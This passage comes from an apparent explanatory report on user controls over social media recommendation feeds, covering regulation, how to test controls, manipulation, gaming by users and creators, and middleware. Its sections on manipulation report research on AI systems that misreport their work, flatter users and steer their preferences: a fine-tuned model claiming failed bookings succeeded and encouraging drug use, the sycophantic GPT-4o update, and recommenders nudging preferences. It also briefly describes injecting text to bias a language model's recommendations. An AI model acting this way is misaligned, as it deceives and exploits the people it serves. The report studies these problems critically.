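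Dutch users have had a lasting choice since January, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*. The group spent months testing whether Meta's apps complied with the orders, as it describes in *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). But the orders don't cover users elsewhere in the EU, and Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. As of late July, the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, had not officially interpreted what Article 27 requires here. Fabbri suggests the Commission may prefer to wait and see how companies change their designs after a finding against them.

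### American and Chinese rules

The best-known American state laws on personalized feeds protect children by changing the default. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits companies from giving minors an "addictive feed" unless a parent consents. The term broadly means a feed that selects posts using information about the user. As enacted, the law covers users the company knows are minors, and from January 1, 2027 it also requires companies to take reasonable steps to establish who is an adult. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, also from 2024, has a similar rule, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final regulations.

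Under both laws, a child's feed stays unpersonalized until a parent agrees to change it, so the child doesn't have to keep opting out of personalization. But a 16-year-old who wants recommendations can't turn them on without a parent's consent, and adults gain no right to turn them off. These laws therefore do more than the DSA to overcome inertia, but less to give people control of their own feeds.

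China gives the choice to users of all ages. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require companies to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. When someone switches them off, the company must stop at once. It must also let people select or delete the labels about them that it uses for recommendations. This goes further than Article 38 because it gives people some control over a personalized feed. The rules don't explicitly set how long the "off" setting must last, so the same dispute could arise as in the Netherlands.

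Rules against deception also protect users. Facebook once let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" but still shared it with outside apps that those friends used. Hsu and colleagues cite the case, which ended in a $5 billion settlement, as an example of a control that did less than the company had promised. A company that offered a fake "see less" button could break similar rules, or Article 25 in Europe. A weak button is harder to challenge if the company never said what the button would do. Mozilla therefore recommended that YouTube explain what happens when a user presses a button, for example that they will see fewer videos from this channel but may still see similar channels. Anyone could then test whether the explanation was true.

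### What a proper test would measure

Suppose someone asks a video app to stop showing them sports betting. A test of this control should compare their feed with the feeds of similar people who made the same request, but for whom the app has recorded it and not yet applied it.

| Measure | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Size | How many fewer betting videos appear, as a share of the feed and as a percentage reduction |
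| Delay | How many videos, or hours, pass before the number falls |
| Persistence | Whether the number stays low over the following months, and after the person watches an occasional betting video |
| Spillover | What happens to related videos, such as casino clips and ordinary football highlights |

Measuring a control's effect requires both the percentage reduction and the absolute reduction, because either can mislead alone. A 43% reduction might mean only ten fewer unwanted videos in 1,000. For someone recovering from a gambling problem, the number of unwanted videos that remain may matter more than either figure.

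Detecting a small effect also takes a lot of data. If 2.3% of recommendations resemble a rejected video and a button cuts that share by 11%, a researcher would need roughly 52,000 recommendations with the button and 52,000 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One person seeing 200 recommendations a day would take about 17 months to collect them. Detecting a 43% cut would take about 2,800 of each, or four weeks. These estimates treat every recommendation as independent, so the real requirements would be higher. Platforms have enough users to run such a test in a day or two, but outsiders need thousands of volunteers or access to the company's data.

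Delay is easier to measure, and researchers could measure it to check Meta's promise that Facebook will adapt to a request within the same session. If the share of betting videos does not fall until two days later, Meta has broken that promise, even if the request eventually works.

For a setting to persist, the app has to remember it, which was the issue in the Dutch case, and the setting has to keep affecting the feed, which was the issue in the TikTok experiment. An app could list "no sports betting" among a user's preferences for a year while betting videos gradually returned. To test for this, researchers could have some accounts watch one in every ten betting videos that appear, instead of all of them, and see how many views it takes to undo the request.

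Spillover can be good or bad. Someone avoiding betting would probably be glad to lose casino clips too, and might find the control useless if the app replaced betting videos with them. But they may still want football highlights, and a control that removed those too would score very well in a test that counted only betting videos. Researchers would have to ask each person beforehand which related topics they wanted to keep.

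## Does control protect people from manipulation?

Manipulation means changing what a person wants or chooses, to serve the goals of a system or its owner, in ways the person would not endorse. A "not interested" button can work as intended and still leave someone open to it. The argument that control protects people is that it changes a recommender's incentives. A recommender that ranks posts by predicted replies is rewarded for provoking people, but the reward is smaller if part of the score depends on what they say they want. *CTRL-Rec* makes this argument for written requests, which it presents as a way to counteract the divisive posts that engagement ranking can amplify.

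The claim that control protects people from manipulation assumes that what people say they want differs from what they engage with, and that a feed built on their stated wishes would exploit them less. An audit of Twitter tested both assumptions.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown the person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. This second feed shows what people would see without the ranking, so any difference between the two comes from the ranking.

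People then judged the tweets in random order. They said what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan the tweet was, whether it was hostile to a political group and how it changed their feelings about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

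| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

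If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Most of the other differences are smaller. People wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the company would not have learned from time spent that people wanted the ranked political tweets less.

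The researchers then made a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets by putting the ones each person wanted first and the unwanted ones last, and keeping the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility toward the reader's own side, but about as much toward the other side. Its effect on readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

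So people got a calmer feed that agreed with them more. The small pool may partly explain this narrowing, because engagement had selected about half of the tweets and civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers added a goal that users hadn't chosen, breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer leaned further toward the reader's own side.

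Milli and colleagues did this re-ranking as an exploratory analysis, and nobody used the resulting feed. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and some may have denied wanting angry tweets to make a better impression. Still, the audit supports the claim that ranking tweets by what people say they want would remove some of the provocation that engagement ranking adds.

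*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, the study of X users described earlier, suggests that a mismatch between the feed and users' values could grow over time, because each reply objecting to a post may bring more posts like it. If so, a setting that lowered the weight the algorithm gives to replies would help. The study can't show whether a feed changes what people want, because it surveyed them only once.

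### Obeying every setting

The main objection is that a system can follow every setting and still change the person who chooses the settings. Suppose someone asks for variety and spends 5 minutes a session on their feed, while people who ask only for football spend 8. For two sessions, the system shows them a variety of subjects, but it picks excellent football clips and dull items about everything else. They give up after 3 minutes each time, conclude that football is the only thing worth watching, and change their setting to football.

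minutes over ten sessions if the system leaves the person alone: 10 × 5 = 50

minutes if it nudges them: 2 × 3 + 8 × 8 = 70

An auditor who compared the feed with the setting would find no violation in any of the ten sessions. The nudging loses 4 minutes at first and gains 3 in each later session, so it yields a net gain if the system's training counts four or more sessions.

A system that maximizes satisfaction ratings instead of minutes spent still has an incentive to change what people ask for. If people who ask for football rate their feeds 8 out of 10 and people who ask for variety rate theirs 5, the system can raise its ratings by getting people who ask for variety to ask for football instead. When people state an objective, the system gains less from exploiting their impulses, but it can gain more from changing their stated wishes.

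A ranker that scores each post for its immediate appeal does not plan this way. But some platforms have adopted reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximize a total reward over many steps. A company could also unknowingly choose a ranker that nudges people, if it tested two versions for several months and kept the one that led to more viewing.

### Manipulation in simulations

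*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines this behavior, which it calls "user tampering." In the paper's causal diagram, a recommendation affects what the person clicks next, which is the intended route to reward. It also affects the person's interests, which the system can't observe directly, and those interests affect later clicks. User tampering is possible when the system can raise its reward by this second route. A system is actually doing it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect anyone's later interests.

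Their simulation had a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing news source. Each simulated user had a chance of clicking on posts from each source, such as 40% for the left-wing source and 10% for each of the others. The researchers assumed, based loosely on studies of polarization, that seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's posts. A reinforcement learning system then made 30 recommendations to each user.

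With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it recommended left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it gave centrists what they liked because nothing in the simulation could polarize them. A left-wing user who had asked to see other points of view would have thought in the second quarter that the system was doing what they asked.

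A much simpler recommender, which experimented for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. So the manipulation gained little, but the learning system learned to manipulate every time the researchers retrained it. The result depends on the polarizing effect they built in and doesn't show how strong any such effect is in real feeds.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company might detect such changes before releasing a recommender. The method trains a model on past feeds and choices to infer people's preferences and how they change. The company can then simulate the same people using the new recommender. To judge whether the changes are worrying, the method compares the simulated preferences with people's original preferences and with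 those they would have developed if a recommender had shown them random items. The researchers call the change under random items "natural".

They tested the method on simulated users and also trained a recommender to do well by all three standards at once.

| Recommender trained to maximize | Value by the person's current preferences | By their original preferences | By their "natural" preferences |
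|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender scored best by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had no value by the preferences people started with. The second did far better by those original preferences, but engagement was about 30% lower, which is a large sacrifice for a company to make voluntarily. The researchers had also designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice. In the large platform experiments of 2020, changing how people's feeds were ranked for several weeks barely changed their political attitudes, which is some reassurance about the short term.

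### Which version of the person should count?

If a feed can change what people want, "give people what they want" is ambiguous. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways to resolve the ambiguity. Three of them correspond to satisfying the current, original and later settings, respectively.

In a variant of the football example, the minutes are ratings. The person who wanted variety would rate a football session 1, and the football fan they later become would look back on each nudging session and rate it 6.

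| Whose ratings count | Leave the person alone | Nudge them toward football | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at the time of each session | 50 | 2 × 3 + 8 × 8 = 70 | Nudge |
| The person at the start | 50 | 2 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 14 | Leave alone |
| The person at the end | 50 | 2 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 76 | Nudge |

**The current setting** rewards a system for making people easy to please, though it seems the natural choice because the person living through each session rates it. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to if he came to believe them. By Bob's judgment, the first one loses the system 100 points and each later one earns it 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

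**The original setting** protects the person who wanted variety, but it can't distinguish manipulation from growing up. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he sets up his feed, the system should keep showing them to him, and even win him back if he starts to doubt them. It can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his first wish would persuade him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though it made him miserable.

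**The later setting** is appealing because people often end up grateful for a demanding teacher or a difficult book. But it gives a system the most freedom to manipulate, because the person it has changed also judges the change. In the football example, nudging wins by 12 to 10 even if the experiment stops after the two nudging sessions. The usual way to train chat assistants resembles this objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment.

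Making a system look only one step ahead helps in some cases, including the football example, where nudging produces a gain, judged by the current setting, only from the fourth session. But such a system will also choose clickbait for the immediate clicks, because it ignores the later loss of trust that a system planning further ahead would count.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) also consider a system that acts only if every version of the person would think the result at least as good as having no system at all. This rule stops the system from converting Bob, but in his case it also stops the system from doing anything else. Mathematics can't settle the choice, because the same numbers can describe good and bad influence. For example, if the two dull sessions were cello lessons and the next eight were a lifelong pleasure, many people would want the nudge.

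### Assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants provide evidence on this question because their users give explicit feedback. Pressing thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a video, so if asking people were enough to prevent manipulation, training on their approval should be fairly safe.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setup, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users discussed temptations such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who gave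 encouragement good ratings.

The model did so even when only 2% of the users were susceptible. It picked them out from their descriptions, even when those didn't reveal that the users were gullible, and gave the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original, so a company relying on them could have missed the harm.

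The safeguards had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the first model from lying, but it learned to talk people out of traveling instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

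The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward it. It does show that a small minority could be enough for a model to learn that behavior. The model could learn to treat that minority differently, so the good judgment of the other 98% didn't protect them.

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because small-scale tests suggested that users liked it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to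 withdraw it on April 28.

OpenAI believes that several changes, including some to memory, combined to cause the problem, so the ratings may be only partly responsible. In its first statement, reproduced on its community forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

Later research also found that people can approve of a system that doesn't benefit them. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it, possibly because the model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Yet they trusted that model more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to use it again.

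*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk.

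Some people who sent messages Claude wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A rating given before they sent the message could not have reflected this regret. But Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they usually couldn't see what people did next. They also acknowledge that some people may want to defer to an assistant, in which case the high ratings would be sincere.

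A user can write "tell me when I'm wrong" in their custom instructions, which may reduce open flattery. This instruction is less likely to help when the assistant hides a failed booking, since the user has no reason to suspect one.

### When control makes people less careful

Having a control could even increase the danger. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein ran three experiments on privacy. In one, students answered questions for a profile on a new university networking site. Some were told that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group revealed less, although strangers were less likely to see their answers. Across the experiments, people who felt more in control of publication were more willing to disclose sensitive information, even when this left them more exposed.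 The researchers call this the control paradox.

Similarly, someone who has asked a feed for "reliable health advice" might check the next health video less carefully because they feel they chose it. The privacy experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because deciding what to reveal is different from deciding what to believe. The effect also requires people to feel in control, and in Hsu and colleagues' feed experiment even a working slider barely made people feel that way. The paradox may matter more for a chat assistant that follows detailed personal instructions than for a feed with a menu that people rarely open.

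### Safeguards

A cooling-off period, which delays a change of setting, makes most sense for changes that loosen a limit, such as allowing betting videos again. A request to block them should take effect at once. In the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells an assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it for fast food. Making her wait a day would help distinguish a craving from a change of mind without holding her to the first instruction forever.

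Delays do less against gradual influence. Suppose the football setting takes effect only after seven more varied sessions of 5 minutes each. Over ten sessions, nudging would then yield 6 + 35 + 8 = 49 minutes, compared with 50 for leaving the person alone. Over 100 sessions, it would yield 769 minutes, compared with 500. The delay would hardly matter to a company that plans for years of use, and the person would still want football when it ended.

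Platforms could also ask people for their settings outside the feed, for example on a separate page once a month. People would then answer without a gripping video in front of them. Participants in the Twitter audit answered this way too, and their answers differed from their behavior. This should help when the problem is impulse. But people would still have their changed tastes, the platform would still write the questions, and many people would never visit the page.

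The most direct safeguard against gradual change is to check a feed against the person's earlier aims. The penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested in 2022 does this automatically, but it needs a good model of how people's preferences change, and it uses a random feed as its standard for natural change, which is strange. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise the related objection that a system relying on an old model of someone's tastes would serve them badly if they had become interested in politics on their own.

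A simpler check would leave the decision to the person. An app could display the message, "In March you asked for variety. Four-fifths of your feed is now football. Is that what you want?" Someone who hadn't noticed the change might reverse it. But once Bob believed the conspiracy theories, he would answer yes and keep seeing them. To protect people like him, the app could let users specify at the start which changes they would welcome and which they would want a warning about, though few people can predict what might change their minds.

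Companies can also stop treating users' approval as decisive. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests looked good. This adds the judgment of people the model wasn't trained to please, but they work for the company that profits from it.

Outsiders would learn more from a long experiment on the settings. A platform could give a randomly chosen group a simple ranker with no long-term objective, leave everyone else with the usual ranker, and compare what the two groups ask for after a year. If people with the usual ranker had moved further toward the subjects that hold attention longest, the ranker would probably be the cause. Researchers could then show people their old requests and ask whether they were glad of the change.

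## Can the controls be gamed?

People can mislead a system by using it strategically, which means pressing a button or acting in a feed to produce a later effect rather than to report a sincere preference. For example, someone might like a dull video in the hope of getting better ones on the same subject, or a group might report a post to hide it from everyone else. People who make or sell content have an especially strong motive to do this because rankings affect how many people see their work.

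### Teaching your own feed

Many people already try to train their feeds. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they did something to influence future recommendations. One person pressed like on animal and comedy videos when the feed got too dark. Another hid an interest in hiking from TikTok by not following any hikers.

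Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether people behave differently when they think an algorithm is learning from them (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, 2024). They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analyzed the results of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, some people read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no such information. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so personalized song choices couldn't explain any difference in behavior.

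People who thought likes and dislikes mattered more used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered more. Those who expected recommendations also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped three more within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have spent the session teaching the algorithm instead of enjoying the music. Some people may have followed a hint in the instructions, but that can't fully explain the results, because the group that read about listening time rated fewer songs than the group given no information, even though its instructions didn't mention ratings.

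In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described doing similar things on real platforms. That figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied a lot over ten attempts. The study didn't test whether these tactics get people better recommendations.

They can in theory. In an example from Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, a film site sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and people who will watch anything. One person enjoys four in five horror films and one in five comedies. If they click on everything they like, the site puts them in the third group and recommends equal amounts of each:

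share of recommendations they enjoy = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

If users ignore all comedies, even the ones they would enjoy, the site classifies them as horror fans, and 99% of the films it recommends to them are horror. They then enjoy about 80% of what they see.

The site benefits too, because it gets more clicks. But its records now make it look as if this person never wants a comedy. The site would therefore expect showing less horror to lose it nearly all of their clicks, although they might well start clicking on comedies once they had no reason to avoid them. Cen and colleagues prove that a site can even expect fewer clicks from a change that would bring more. The same uncertainty affects A/B tests. If people press "like" more often with a new ranker, they may prefer its recommendations, or they may be working harder to correct them.

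### How one person's tactics mislead the system about others

Recommenders also use each person's record to predict what similar people want. In Haupt and colleagues' model, people with minority tastes may avoid popular content they enjoy so that the system doesn't classify them with the majority. This can help each of them while making the system worse at identifying the group.

Suppose 20% of a music app's users are folk fans and the rest are pop fans, and both groups like 80% of pop songs. If everyone plays what they like, a newcomer who plays one pop song has given the app no clue about which group they belong to. The chance that they are a folk fan stays at 20%. Now suppose 60% of folk fans skip every pop song, for fear that pop will take over their feed. Folk fans as a group then play only 32% of the pop songs they see, and Bayes' rule gives a different answer for the newcomer:

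chance of being a folk fan = (0.20 × 0.32) / (0.20 × 0.32 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.09

A sincere folk fan who plays one pop song now looks less than half as likely to want folk, so they have a reason to start skipping pop too. Haupt and colleagues prove, for a model with two groups, that when a group distorts its behavior, its members would do at least as well if they all stopped.

One suggested remedy is an automatic incognito mode, in which the platform promises to ignore plays of songs that nearly everyone likes. Folk fans could then listen to pop hits without changing their recommendations. The platform would lose some information, but little about how people's tastes differ. About 30% of the TikTok users surveyed said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode.

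Explicit controls can also reduce the need for such tactics. A folk fan who can press "more folk" doesn't have to give up a pop song to get more folk. Companies may instead be tempted to switch to signals people don't know about, such as scrolling speed. Cen and colleagues warn that this could start a cat-and-mouse game, because people who find out may start to scroll strategically too. They suggest offering several algorithms and better ways to give feedback.

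### When groups press the same button

Reports, blocks and "see less" clicks are much more useful to an attacker if the platform pools them across users. Facebook's model of negative feedback, described earlier, used clicks from a small share of people to improve what others saw. An organized group could use the same mechanism to bury a post.

Suppose a ranker subtracts 5 times the predicted chance that someone will press "see less", and predicts that chance from the share of earlier viewers who pressed it. A tutorial would score 0.30 without this penalty. Of its first 10,000 viewers, 10 sincerely press the button, so the score is 0.30 − 5 × 0.001 = 0.295. Then another 300 of those viewers press it because they dislike the author. The predicted chance rises to 0.031 and the score falls to 0.145. A rival tutorial that scores 0.20 now ranks above this one for all later viewers, because of button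 presses by 3% of the earlier ones.

For *When Users Control the Algorithms*, Burrell, Kahn and colleagues (2019) collected 8,875 tweets that mentioned Twitter's algorithm, mostly from late 2018, and coded 718 of them. About 17% of the coded tweets involved attempts to control the algorithm. Separately, one user complained that people were flagging role-play tweets that contained words such as "kill" to get accounts suspended. The sample included only people already interested in the algorithm, so the 17% doesn't show how common such attempts are among all users. The tweets also can't show how often the attempts worked.

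Some attempts had motives that many people would share. Users organized to report accounts that they believed belonged to pedophiles, and one of them reported posts as threats of violence while wondering which category would be most effective. If a platform asked these users whether they sincerely objected to the accounts, they would truthfully say yes, even though their reports may have been inaccurate.

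Groups can also try to control which content gets attention by engaging with it or refusing to. Some Twitter users asked others to post screenshots of politicians' tweets instead of retweeting them, so that criticism wouldn't spread the original. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies the reverse, in which people organize to amplify content. This is one way users can act collectively with their data.

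Pooled reports can be unfair even if nobody coordinates them. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) concludes that bias toward people's own group can drive reports as much as concern about harm does. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B see two equally abusive posts, one attacking each group. Each person has a 20% chance of reporting the post that attacks their own group and a 5% chance of reporting the other. On average, the post attacking group A would get 170 reports and the post attacking group B would get 80.

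| Post | Reports from A | Reports from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuses group A | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| Abuses group B | 40 | 40 | 80 |

Every report is justified, but a platform that counted them would treat the first post as more than twice as bad. It could correct for this by averaging the two groups' reporting rates, but it would have to know or guess who belonged to which group, and many people would rather it didn't.

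### What the defenses cost

Cunningham and colleagues describe three ways platforms limit the strategic use of controls: capping signals, normalizing them and giving users trust scores. They don't give formulas, but simple versions show how each could protect the tutorial and what sincere users might lose.

| Defense | Tutorial's score after the attack | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.145 | – |
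| Count at most 100 clicks per post | 0.25 | People who need protection from a post that thousands reject |
| Divide each click by the number that account made this month (50 for the group, 1 for the others) | 0.292 | People who often have good reason to click |
| Weight clicks by trust (0.2 for the group, 0.9 for the others) | 0.27 | Newcomers, and people who disagree with the moderators |

All three keep the tutorial above its rival. But if 2,000 of the 10,000 people who see a scam press the button, the cap also counts them as 100 and cuts the scam's penalty from 1.0 to 0.05. Normalization would make each report from someone facing a harassment campaign count for less as the abuse got worse.

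Trust scores depend on how the platform decides which reports were right. If moderators don't understand a slur in a minority language, they may reject accurate reports from the people who do. Those people's trust scores could then fall, making their next reports easier to ignore.

Platforms can also use trust scores to decide whether a report should lower a post's rank immediately or go to a human reviewer first. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its reviewers check first. Human review makes it harder for a false report to lower a post's rank, but harmful posts may stay up while they wait for review, and many false reports can still waste reviewers' time.

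Another option is to look for agreement among different kinds of people. Facebook found that adding up varied negative reactions for each account helped it identify accounts that posted low-quality content. An organized group of similar people would have less influence under such a system, but so would a small community facing abuse that nobody else notices.

In survey responses reported in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024), 20 people said platforms need to prevent abuse of flagging. They wanted platforms to check that each flag came from a human and had no political agenda behind it. Detecting bots is hard, and checking for a political agenda is harder because the platform would have to judge people's motives.

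Random surveys are harder to game because the platform chooses whom to ask. If it surveys 10,000 of its 10 million users at random, it reaches an average of 0.3 members of an organized group of 300. But a survey is a poor substitute for a control, since a person with an urgent complaint can't choose to be in the sample.

### Writing for the ranker

People who make content have long adapted it to engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis which found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mostly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. Hu and Jagadeesan point out that creators also have a reason to plan ahead, because what they produce today affects what the algorithm learns and what it recommends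 later.

Giving viewers more control changes what makers have to imitate to reach them. Many Bluesky users follow custom feeds on particular topics, and most of these feeds select posts by matching keywords or hashtags. A maker can therefore get an unrelated advertisement into a gardening feed by adding gardening terms to it. This is called keyword or hashtag stuffing, and it takes attention from people who write about gardening. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 feed creators for *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*. One of them runs a nature feed that matches emoji and hashtags, and has to manage spam and self-promotion. The interviews don't show how much of the content in topic feeds is stuffed.

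Stricter matching can also exclude sincere posts. A feed that rejects posts with more than five hashtags would lose a sincere post that uses many hashtags because it is about a garden that is also a school, a charity and a home for bees. Feed creators could check posts by hand, but most are unpaid hobbyists.

A language model can assess what a post means, so irrelevant hashtags should affect its scores less often. But people who want a high score can still write for the model instead of for the audience. In a 2024 experiment with fictitious coffee machines, Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju showed that adding text to a product's information could make a language model recommend that product more prominently. A feed that ranks posts by how well they fit a written request could have the same weakness.

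The trials of CTRL-Rec and the Bonsai feed builder provide little evidence of how serious gaming would be. The film descriptions in CTRL-Rec existed before the system did, so nobody had written them to score well with its judge. Bonsai's testers built too few feeds for most advertisers to bother gaming. If a major platform ranked millions of feeds this way, content makers would have much more to gain from gaming them.

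Platforms could compare a description with the video itself, or ask viewers whether the video matched their request. Checking the video costs more and could penalize honest creators with an unusual style. If platforms ask viewers, rivals could falsely report that a video didn't match.

### Private and pooled controls

Other people have little reason to attack a control that changes only one user's feed. A user who clicks "see less" on posts they actually like mostly makes their own feed worse. Burrell and colleagues don't count attempts to shape one's own feed as gaming, because these attempts don't use up a shared resource or make anyone else's experience worse.

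A control can affect other people's feeds as well as the user's own. On X, blocking an account removes its posts from the blocker's feed, but the block can also help train the model that ranks similar posts lower in other people's feeds. A platform could treat these two effects differently. If someone facing harassment blocks 200 accounts in a day, all 200 should disappear from their feed at once, even if the platform discounts most of those blocks when it trains the shared model. Discounting them would protect other people's feeds from manipulation without reducing that person's control over their own.

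Keeping every control private would be safer, but each person would have to reject the same scam for themselves. A private button would also lose the reduction in inflammatory content that Facebook got from pooling. Shared blocklists are a compromise. Software helped some groups on Twitter deal with mob harassment by blocking an account for every member when one member blocked it. A malicious member could misuse such a list, but only against people who had joined, and they could leave.

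Some pooled settings can't work this way because they set one rule for everyone, such as how much comments should count. These settings are closer to votes, and people may exaggerate their preferences unless the method for combining them is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting their own.

Private controls don't stop creators from gaming a feed either. If a million people separately ask for calm history documentaries, creators have a reason to pass off other videos as calm history documentaries, even though none of those people can affect another's settings. Varied settings help, because a post designed to provoke replies gets no boost from them in the feed of someone who has set the comment weight to zero. But if only a few percent of people change their settings, creators can ignore them and keep writing for the default.

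## Can people choose a third party to rank for them?

Most people leave their settings alone, and those who change them have to keep doing so as their interests shift. Middleware would let users give that job to a third party. The platform would keep the posts and accounts, while a provider the user chooses would decide which posts to show and in what order. Someone who wanted a tutorial ranked above a quarrel could pick a provider that ignores comments when ranking, instead of finding the comment weight and lowering it.

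### The case for middleware

The idea became widely known in November 2020 through the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama led the group, which proposed "an editorial layer between the dominant internet platforms and consumers". Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) quote that definition in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* and try to turn the proposal into something people could build.

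The argument was mainly political. A few companies decide which news and opinions millions of people see, and nobody elects their executives. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Fukuyama says such companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what to amplify or suppress. If many providers made those decisions, no single executive could sway the whole debate.

Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that middleware would work better than antitrust remedies. *The Future of Platform Power* (Keller, 2021) suggests this is because a social network becomes more useful as more people join, so if regulators broke one up, people might gather in one place again. Middleware creates competition over ranking while everyone stays on the same network. Keller, a former Google lawyer, also thinks it is compatible with the First Amendment, which stops the American government from making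 platforms remove many kinds of misinformation or carry particular messages. She imagines Disney offering a family version of Facebook, or a racial justice group offering its own view of YouTube.

### Privacy, cost, quality and fragmentation

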